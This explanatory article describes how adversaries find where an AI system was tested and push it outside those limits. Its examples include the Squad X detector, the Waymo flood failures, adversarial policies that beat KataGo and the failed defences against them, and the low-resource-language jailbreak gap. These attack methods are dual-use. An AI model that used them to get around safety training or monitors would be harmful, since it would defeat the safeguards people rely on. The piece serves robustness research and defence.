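# Adversaries who learn an AI system's tested limits and push it past them

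## What is a validated envelope, and why would an opponent care where it ends?

Developers can't test an AI system under every condition. The conditions in which testing has shown that the system works well enough make up its *validated envelope*. The system's *validity limits* are the stated bounds of that envelope, such as how much fog, what speed, which languages, or which types of target. Ordinary users want to know these limits so they can stay inside them, but an opponent may want to know them to create untested conditions, where failure is more likely and nobody has measured how much more likely. An opponent who studies a system and changes tactics in response is usually called an *adaptive adversary*.

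The best-known example comes from Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to give infantry squads robots and sensors that would warn them of people approaching. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). He heard it from Phil Root, who was running Squad X by 2019, according to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a detector so that it could learn what people look like. On the seventh day, as Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it, Root challenged the Marines to get close enough to touch the robot without setting off the detector. All eight who tried succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept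 up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another walked in behind a small fir tree.

A model's *training distribution* is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind occurred. The Squad X detector learned from examples of people walking. Inputs unlike a model's training examples are *out of distribution*, and the model may handle them well or badly, because its training didn't determine how it would respond to them. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) quotes a passage in which Scharre says the detector failed because it had learned to spot walking humans, not somersaults, boxes or trees. The Marines could work that out without access to the software, because they had been the training data.

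The box and the somersault exposed different failures, though accounts of the trial tend to treat them as one. A somersaulting Marine was in plain view, so the detector failed at the task it was built for, recognising visible people. The two Marines under the box were hidden, and even a perfect detector of visible people would have missed them. A human sentry would still have challenged the box, because someone had to be moving it. The system was supposed to notice people approaching, and its training covered only part of that task.

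The story is limited evidence. It rests on Root's recollection, the press accounts give no detection rates, and Business Insider could not establish when the trial took place. A DARPA spokesperson told the outlet that the system was an early prototype, and that in the next experiment detection exceeded expectations in a much harder environment. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has advanced a long way since then. Training on somersaults would presumably have fixed that particular failure. Scharre's more lasting point was that there will always be more edge cases, and that an army faces opponents who look for them.

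### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles have gone furthest in writing such limits down. They use the term *operational design domain* (ODD) for the conditions in which engineers designed a vehicle to operate safely. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE International, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

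Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a public operational design domain (ODD) for California, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last approved in November 2025. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog within a mapped area. Its only weather exclusion is that the cars may not drive themselves when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the roadway. If a car meets conditions outside its operating parameters, the driving system should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. Waymo can also tighten the parameters from day to day for certain hours, road features or kinds of weather.

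Other domains are much smaller. When the California DMV (2023) approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the permit covered designated highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour, and excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. A narrow domain like this has many declared limits, and any ordinary drive comes near some of them. Waymo's domain has few declared limits but contains an enormous variety of situations, and including all rain does not mean that anybody has tested all rain. The validated envelope depends on what testers found after engineers had designed the system for the conditions recorded in the ODD.

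The idea has a mathematical form, which Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, builds up from a list of attributes A₁, …, Aₙ, such as road type, the presence of pedestrians, and speed. Each attribute Aᵢ has a set of possible values Dᵢ. The *operational domain*, meaning everything a vehicle could encounter, is the set of all combinations of those values:

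OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD of a particular vehicle is a subset of OD, namely the combinations in which its engineers built it to operate safely. That subset can be infinite, so nobody can write it out. What engineers write is a specification, a finite list of statements that are each true or false at a given time and place. Shakeri's example has three:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrians present = false
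- speed ≤ 60 km/h

The vehicle is inside the ODD exactly when all three statements hold. This gives an opponent an advantage over the operator, who has to keep all three true, because the opponent can choose whichever one is easiest to make false.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that Europe's aviation safety agency has extended the definition from cars to any AI-based system. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually exact example from railways. For a system that examines images of a part, experts set an acceptable range of brightness, a maximum rotation of 30 degrees either way, and a maximum displacement of 5 millimetres. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes more generally that the conditions are part of any claim about performance. The claim that a detector finds 95 per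 cent of people is incomplete unless it specifies which people, where they are, and what they are doing.

For a military classifier (a program that sorts what a sensor picks up into categories such as tank, truck or person), the list would cover the types of target, the sensor, the range and angle of view, the terrain and season, and any camouflage or decoys the testers tried. The Squad X prototype's list would have included only people walking upright. For a language model, the natural attributes are the language, subject, length and format of the conversation, and the tools the model can use. Conversations have no standard list of attributes as roads do, so a language model's envelope is often implicit in whichever tests its developers happened to run. The envelope can also differ by purpose. A model may be able to answer in a language in which hardly anyone has checked whether it refuses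 dangerous requests, and some jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent) exploit that kind of gap.

### Written limits and real limits

For a pump or a circuit board, the written limit is usually close to the real one. Engineers build the part for a temperature range and fit a sensor that shows when the temperature leaves it. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that thinking about machine learning in the same way is misleading. People define an operating domain in terms of rain, junctions and cyclists, but the model works on arrays of numbers, and the boundaries that matter to it may not fall where a person would draw them. Fog that hinders a driver may not affect the model, and the model may misread a painted wall that would confuse no driver. In their example, an image-recognition model labelled a piece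 of street art a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated test car kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. They propose probing the trained model to find its actual operating domain, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

A more basic reason for the mismatch is that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot specify a task completely, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) observes. If somebody could write down everything that makes a patch of pixels a runway, a conventional program might be able to recognize one. The written domain for a learned system will therefore inevitably be an approximation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes a similar point about testing, that nobody can list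 every conceivable driving situation.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate these gaps with a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it if it appeared in only a handful of training images. A third sign, also inside the ODD, may have been in the training data and still not been learned, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score and the resulting model happened to miss that sign.

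Guerin and others found that a model can also succeed on inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that resemble it. Dario and colleagues cite this finding and therefore distinguish three regions: the ODD, the training distribution, and the set of inputs on which the model is reliable. Only the last determines whether an attack works, and nobody, including the developer, knows its full extent.

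Published validity limits suggest to an opponent where a model may fail, but they don't guarantee that it will. The model might classify the Chinese sign correctly. The neglected European sign is more useful to an opponent because no document warns the operator about it, but it is also harder to find, since the opponent can't read about it either.

### Drift, perturbation and poisoning

Systems often leave their envelopes even when no adversary pushes them. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines *data drift* as a significant change in incoming data compared with the training data. Hodge and colleagues list ordinary causes, including blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings, and more rain or fog than the designers anticipated. One common form is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input x and its correct label y, p(y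 | x), stays the same. This happens when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. The Squad X detector also faced more or less this shift when the Marines began to somersault, because the inputs changed but the correct label was still "person."

The same formula applies whether nightfall or a Marine changes the inputs. Weather doesn't change in response to the model's mistakes, but an opponent can repeat whatever caused one. In *deliberate displacement*, an opponent chooses the new conditions because the system is likely to handle them badly. The opponent may alter the scene, wait for fog before acting, or use *spoofing*, which means feeding a sensor or classifier a false or misleading scene or signal.

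Nobody set out to exploit Waymo's trouble with water in 2026, but it is a useful comparison because the cars failed in two opposite ways. On April 20 an empty robotaxi in Texas drove into a flooded stretch of road. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that might be too deep to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo put extra limits on their operation while it worked on a permanent fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). In November, during a storm in San Francisco, several of the company's cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, although the written domain for California includes all rain. Waymo paused the service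 there, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

Two kinds of deliberate attack should also be distinguished from displacement. The first uses *adversarial examples* in the narrow sense, which are ordinary inputs with a tiny calculated change, such as a photograph whose pixels have been altered too slightly for a person to notice. The lighting, weather and subject all remain within the ODD, and the attack depends on how the particular model processes numbers. Displacement needs no such calculation, and the change is often obvious to bystanders, as with the giggling box. The two can overlap, since a calculated pattern on a real object is also an unusual sight.

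The other is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the examples before or during training so that the model learns something false. If the Marines had spent the first six days walking in a misleading way to get past the detector on the seventh, that would have been poisoning. Instead, they walked normally, the detector learned what it was supposed to, and they got past it on the seventh day by behaving differently. Screening the training data for tampering would have found nothing.

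### An unnoticed error or a forced stop

An opponent who pushes a system past its limits may want either of two results. One is an *unnoticed error*, in which the system gives a wrong answer and keeps operating as if it were right. Squad X is a clear example because the robot raised no alarm, and a squad relying on it would have believed that nobody was there. Neural networks are prone to this because, as Dario and colleagues note, they are often overconfident when they are wrong.

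The usual defence combines a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks during use whether conditions are still inside the envelope, with *abstention*, which means declining to decide, or handing over to a person, when an input looks unfamiliar. An opponent can exploit this defence by creating conditions that a cautious system is built to refuse. This second result, the *forced stop*, requires no mistake by the machine. Stopping is also a legal duty in Europe, where the EU's type-approval rules require an automated vehicle to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its ODD, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

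Which result is more useful depends on the opponent's goal. Someone trying to get past a guard robot needs it to make an error, but someone trying to block a street or take a sensor out of action for ten minutes may only need the system to stop. Protecting against one result can also make the other easier to cause. A Squad X detector that flagged every unfamiliar moving shape for a Marine to check would probably have caught all eight intruders, but it would also have let an opponent keep the squad busy with empty boxes.

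## Why does a good test record say so little once an opponent chooses the conditions?

Suppose 10,000 people had walked up to the Squad X detector in testing, one at a time, and it had spotted every one. That record would have been accurate, and a Marine doing somersaults would still have got past the detector. A measured failure rate is an average over the test conditions, weighted by how often each occurred. Because nobody somersaulted in the test, the detector's weakness to somersaults would not have affected the average.

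Reliability engineers call the mix of demands that a system faces in use, with the frequency of each, its *operational profile*. Write pᵢ for the share of cases in which condition i occurs, and fᵢ for the system's failure rate in that condition. The overall failure rate is then

R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

A low overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate under one condition, as long as that condition is rare. A detector that detects everyone who walks and misses everyone who somersaults fails 0.01 per cent of the time if one visitor in 10,000 somersaults, and 100 per cent of the time if they all do.

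### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Assessors of safety-critical software typically require it to handle a fixed number of random demands without a single failure, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). If the true failure rate is x and the tests are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ, the formula from which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts. A 95 per cent upper bound is the value of x at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

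(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent.

Even without an opponent, that figure depends on how the testers worked. Ten thousand frames of video from one sunny afternoon are closer to one test than to 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes an unlucky case in which dependence between tests makes a clean record likely even for a system that misses its target. Developers can also tune a classifier until it passes, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that choosing the settings after the fact can make the result too optimistic.

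### When the opponent changes the mix

Now let the testing be flawless, and let an opponent change how often each condition occurs, from pᵢ to qᵢ. The new failure rate is the same sum with the new weights:

R′ = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₖfₖ

Each qᵢ equals pᵢ multiplied by the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ. If M is the largest of those ratios, replacing every ratio by M can only make the sum bigger, so

R′ ≤ M × R

The failure rate under the new conditions is at most the old failure rate multiplied by the largest factor by which any condition has become more frequent. The table shows the result of applying this to the 0.03 per cent bound when an opponent can make one condition happen every time.

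| How often the condition occurred in testing | M | Upper bound on the new failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 3 in 10,000 | about 3,333 | 100% |
| Never | infinite | none |

An opponent with less control still does damage. If the opponent makes a condition occur in one case in ten instead of one in 1,000, the ratio is 100, and the bound rises to 3 per cent, a hundred times the figure in the test report.

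A tester who recorded the conditions of each test can get slightly tighter bounds than those in the table. A condition that occurred once in 1,000 tests came up about ten times in 10,000, and the system passed each time. Putting n = 10 into the exact formula gives a bound of 26 per cent, rather than 30. For a condition that came up three times, the bound is 63 per cent, rather than 100. Even so, few people would rely on a sentry that might miss a quarter of intruders.

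All these numbers are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) instead estimates the failure rate of a class of input as 1/(2 + t) after t clean tests. Ten clean tests give about 8 per cent, three give 20 per cent, and none give 50 per cent, which reflects only the starting assumption that every failure rate is equally likely. The method multiplies this estimate by how often the class occurs in ordinary use, so a rare, untested class adds almost nothing to the total risk. If an opponent makes that class occur every time, the estimated risk rises to the full 50 per cent. When the frequencies of the classes change, one of the paper's strategies is to keep testing until the risk returns to its old level, which may take infinitely many tests.

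The inequality also rests on assumptions that an opponent can break:

- **Every condition the opponent can create came up in testing.** If one never did, M is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.
- **The failure rate within each condition stays the same.** "Fog" is itself an average over thin mist and thick fog, and an opponent can wait for the thick kind. Splitting fog into finer categories fixes this, but each category is then rarer in the tests, and M goes up.
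- **The old failure rate is right.** If R is a 95 per cent bound, the new figure is only that reliable too.

More testing helps if the testers know which conditions to test. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent in a condition that occurs once in 1,000 cases takes about ten million random tests, but only 10,000 if all of them are run in that condition. But there are too many possible conditions to test each one this way. In Shakeri's operational domain, ten attributes with five values each already give 9.8 million combinations, and 10,000 tests can cover at most about one in a thousand of them.

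The gap between the two sums is usually described as the difference between *average-case* and *worst-case* performance. Average-case performance is R, weighted by the operational profile. Worst-case performance is the largest fᵢ that anyone can bring about. Ordinary test reports give the average, but someone facing an adaptive adversary needs the worst case, or at least some idea of how hard it would be for an opponent to reach it. The US Defense Department accepts this in principle. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) notes that the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires testing under realistic conditions "including potential adversary action". Some theoretical guarantees hold under any change of conditions, but they rely on letting the system abstain.

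### A champion that loses to a bad player

The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 to practice and to analyze games. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human, and few AI systems have had such a good test record.

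In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run any position through KataGo's neural network and see the output, but they did not use the network's internal numbers. The adversary could make only legal moves.

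The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, so the researchers added a fixed rule against that, and the adversary lost the next 1,000 games. They then attacked the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. It misjudged whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones were safe.

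Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of steps the program explores before choosing a move. At 4,096 visits, enough for it to play well above the level of the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and often that estimate collapsed only one move before it lost the group.

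The adversary is bad enough at Go that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats a program that beats every professional. A ranking by average strength would not have predicted this. The result also shows that a system's real limits can differ from its written ones. Every position in these games was legal, so anybody writing an operational design domain for a Go program would have included them all. The weakness lay inside the domain, as with the rare European road sign.

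The second adversary needed a lot of compute to find the weakness, about 14 per cent of what KataGo's own training used, but reusing it took few resources. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people beat several other leading Go programs the same way. In a forum thread titled *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one poster pointed to a mid-level amateur who had also reported success.

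For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game but won the match 2–1, and commentators had thought even one win would be a success, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game with ordinary good play, avoiding fights and securing territory. The versions of KataGo and the time limits differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, Shin needed two stones to win a close match by playing well, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win by exploiting its weakness.

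### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions that showed the weakness. This worked against the original adversary, which won no games in one 50-game test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

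The most thorough follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was a set of later KataGo networks trained on more of Wu's practice positions. The second put a network through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and the network learned to stop it. The third was a new Go program built on a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. The 27 per cent figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same work by the research group FAR.AI.

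| Defence | Visits per move for the defender | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same network and separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
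| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed the researchers' standard, which was that an adversary trained with little compute should not be able to win reliably. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. These variations look alike to humans, who find them about equally easy to handle, and Tseng and colleagues remark that novices can quickly learn the defence. The networks had learned to handle the examples they practised on, but not the ring in general. One adversary also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though that attack was less effective against deeper search.

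Some results in the table are also encouraging for defenders. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games against a defender with little search, but almost none when the defender had eight times as much. The adversary had used less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute, and more training had stopped improving it. The defences made attacks take more computing, and Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more defensive training of this kind could put an attack out of practical reach. Stopping any one fixed attack took little computing, but finding enough different attacks to practise on took 18 times as much as learning to stop them.

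Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw, since the vision transformer had it too. A program that practises against itself meets only the situations it tends to create. Work on simpler games suggests the same. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Zhou and Riis, who argued that programs trained this way can become champions without becoming experts, and Trudeau and Bowling, who found that starting every practice game from the opening position gives the program too little training on important positions deep in the game. Self-play gives some conditions a tiny pᵢ, and neither training nor testing reveals much about them.

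KataGo's May 2024 network seems to be the latest version anyone has publicly attacked this way. KataGo has kept improving since then, so it is unclear whether a newly trained adversary would beat it in late 2026.

The same cycle of repair and renewed attack also occurs outside board games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns a neural network that identifies which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining cut one attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points, but a new attacker then found another weak spot. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes much the same cycle in a decade of image-recognition research, because each defence addressed a particular attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for language-model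 agents, reruns its search for attacks against whatever defence is in place, since a real attacker can act after the defence is set.

### Models do generalize

Machine learning models routinely handle new inputs, and would be useless if they didn't. The National Academies told the US Air Force that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather "will not be accurate" in such weather. That is too strong, because the model could still be accurate there. KataGo, for example, beats professionals at Go even though almost every serious game soon reaches a position that nobody has ever played. Assuming that a system is as likely to fail as to work in any untested condition would badly underrate most modern systems.

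The reply is right about conditions that arise by chance, but an opponent chooses them deliberately. Suppose a system handles 99 per cent of all untested conditions. Weather, accident and ordinary users will then cause a failure about once in every 100 novel situations, which may be tolerable. By the rule of three, an opponent who can try conditions at random and see the results has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure within about 300 tries (3/0.01). The opponent can then reuse that condition for as long as it works. Better generalization raises the number of tries, to about 30,000 if the system handles 99.99 per cent of untested conditions. A guided search, like the one that trained KataGo's adversaries, can find a failure much faster than random trying.

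Experiments on automated driving show that a system can perform well on average and still fail on rare inputs. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) studied planners, which decide what a car does once other software has located the surrounding vehicles. They tuned a simulated system to cope with typical perception errors, then searched for errors that would score very well on the standard measures of perception yet make the car break a driving rule, for example by colliding. They found such errors for two planners across five urban and highway scenarios. The failures were isolated among the possible inputs, so a car would be unlikely to encounter one by accident, and a random test would be unlikely to find one. The researchers fed the errors directly into the planner, and an attacker at the roadside would still need a way to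 produce them.

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier settings for building a robust system, since the rules are fixed, an opponent has few moves to choose from, and playing safely against a trickster doesn't weaken ordinary play. The second view seems more convincing for systems that work outdoors, where an opponent can vary far more than the position of the next stone. Language models have a further problem, *mismatched generalization*, in which a model's abilities extend to contexts that its safety training did not cover. If only the abilities generalize better, the gap between them and the safety training can widen.

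Unlike many opponents, the Go researchers owned a copy of KataGo and could play against it for as long as they liked, without its developer knowing or anyone shutting them out. An army facing an unfamiliar drone may get only a handful of tries and take losses on each, so a good guess about where the drone's testing stopped helps it a great deal.

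## How do opponents find out where a system was tested?

An army facing an unfamiliar drone can often learn something about its limits. Developers publish documents about their systems, research teams share training data, drones crash with their computers intact, and the people who ran the tests remember what they left out. A manual lists the written limits, while the training data shows what the model learned from, which is only a clue to where it will fail. Somebody has to try the system or watch it fail to find the real limits, as with KataGo, whose weakness did not appear in any document.

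### Published documents

The easiest way to find out is to read what a developer or regulator has published. Anyone can look up the snow limit in Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) for California, or the daylight and speed limits in Mercedes-Benz's permit. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that it had done most of its safety testing in English.

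Some of these limits are more useful to an opponent than others. A car that obeys its snow limit stays parked when it snows, but an opponent can't make it snow. GPT-4 kept answering in other languages, so OpenAI's remark identified conditions in which the model would keep working with less-tested safeguards. An opponent might use an enforced limit to force a system to stop, and look beyond an unenforced one for errors that go unnoticed.

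Makers of military AI advertise what works. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* highlights that the software can detect Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. Readers learn what kind of target the developers had in mind but little about the system's failures, because it may also work well on targets that the article doesn't mention.

### Training data and the people who collected it

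Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, said in Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2018), "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." Someone who has the dataset can look for what is missing from it. Outsiders often have access to the data because good data is scarce and many teams share the same datasets.

One public example is MSTAR, a set of radar images from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes it as containing ten types of vehicle, each centred in the picture and cropped from its surroundings. Academic classifiers have reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on it. An opponent who knew that a classifier had been trained only on MSTAR would know that its training data included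 no other types of vehicle and no vehicles in a wider landscape.

Armies keep much of their data secret, but even a public description of it can reveal a lot. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train AI drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. That footage presumably shows many Russian vehicles in fields and very little jungle. The Russian army can work out roughly how its vehicles appear in the footage without having a copy.

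Insiders know things that no file records. The people who drive the test cars, label the pictures or pose for the cameras may remember what nobody tried. The Squad X Marines are the clearest public example, though they were on the developers' side. A hostile insider who passed on an AI system's limits would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might be too embarrassed to report it. A lack of well-documented cases is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

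### Guessing what the data must contain

An opponent with no documents, data or informants can still work out much of what a dataset contains, because developers mostly photograph what exists. Their pictures of trucks, for example, mostly show ordinary colours. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian troops in Ukraine have painted some vehicles in patterns like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, which could hide them from Ukrainian drones. A Ukrainian version of the article (Чаппл, *Камуфляж «зебри»*) quotes a remark that a pattern missing from a drone's database will make the drone less effective. Even without access to that database, the troops could guess that it contained few striped trucks.

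Armies reasoned like this long before machine learning. In 1999, according to Breaking Defense, Serbian soldiers put warm water in their decoys to deceive NATO's infrared sensors too. They only needed to know that such sensors respond to heat.

The US military has looked for attacks that require equally little inside information. In April 2020 DARPA asked for ideas for disrupting machine vision when "neither the original training set nor the specific vision architecture are available", according to Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*. (A model's *architecture* is its design, such as the number and arrangement of its layers.)

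### Repeated queries and public failures

DARPA's request concerned *black box* attacks, in which the attacker knows nothing of a model's internals, as opposed to *white box* attacks, in which the attacker knows all of them. Reim describes a black box attacker as someone who feeds a program information from outside and looks for cases where it goes wrong. Kellin Pelrine beat a KataGo bot on a public server, where any other player could have tried the same. Chatbots are also open to the public, and each answer or refusal shows the user a little more about how far the safety training extends.

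An army gets far fewer tries. It can put out a decoy and see whether a drone attacks, but it gets one answer per drone, and a miss may have had nothing to do with recognition. But the army knows what is under its camouflage, so it can recognise a mistake that neither the drone's program nor its operator has noticed. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, told reporters in 2020 that something new forces a program to make a choice, and that the program, unlike a person, can't tell that the choice is shallow.

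Opponents can also wait for a system to fail on its own. Anyone could read about Waymo's trouble with flooded roads in its recall documents, and drivers stuck behind its cars in San Francisco could see it for themselves.

In war, the side under attack often has the best view of how a system performs. On July 6, 2026, Russian operators sent a Molniya drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drone carried an experimental system that chose its own target in the last stretch of the flight. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded, killing three people. Witnesses could see the crash, but they could not tell from it alone whether the software had failed to detect the building or had no means of avoiding buildings.

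### Captured drones

Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage, a small Nvidia computer for robots and machine vision that costs several hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, and its object-recognition code was still readable, as Katola also reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). It held images of terrain, and code showing which categories of object the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack. These included petrol station infrastructure, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), and The Insider specifically mentions propane tanks.

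The target types and the terrain would make up a good part of a military system's validity limits, but a list of categories doesn't show how reliably the system recognises each one, from what height or in what light, or which decoys its developers tried. To learn that, someone would have to run the software and measure its performance, as the Go researchers did with their copy of KataGo.

Russian engineers say they have done something like this with the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. Миронов (2026), in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, a report on a Russian state broadcaster's website, relays drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin's account. He said his team had broken into the Hornet's computer and made it find and destroy targets in simulated missions until they fully understood how it worked. He also said they had obtained data libraries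 that the Ukrainian army used.

Kuzyakin had already described the drone in October. He said it flies to a road, turns along it and searches for the types of object in its database, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He also said it makes mistakes with similar objects, and the headline of Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026) gives trucks and buses as the example. The only source for all of this is Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer who has obvious reasons to belittle an enemy weapon. If the December account is true, though, his team could query one captured Hornet as often as they wanted.

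Most published reports on captured weapons contain much less. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes a Shahed drone that carried an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin processor when Ukrainian forces shot it down in June 2025. Ukrainian intelligence found the same processor in the V2U, a smaller attack drone with image-recognition software, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The agency also found it in a cruise missile, but wrote only that the computer "may indicate" the use of AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile*, 2026).

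The agency says it publishes these parts lists to help Ukraine and its partners identify foreign technology and block the supply (ArmyInform, *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile*, 2026). If its analysts have also learned where the recognition software fails, Ukraine would benefit more from keeping that secret. Armies therefore probably learn more from wreckage than the public record shows.

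### Which routes secrecy could close

Civilian opponents don't have to shoot anything down, since they can buy the car or download the program. That limits what secrecy can achieve for anything on general sale. For the other routes, the effect varies a good deal:

| Route | What secrecy could do |
|---|---|
| Published documents | Close it, unless the law requires publication |
| Training data | Close it for data that nobody has shared yet |
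| Insiders | Narrow it, by telling fewer people |
| Repeated queries | Close it for private systems, and only slow it for public ones |
| Captured hardware | Slow it, mainly through encryption |
| Purchased hardware | Protect the software inside for a while, but not prevent testing |
| Failures seen in the field | Very little, because the opponent is often there |
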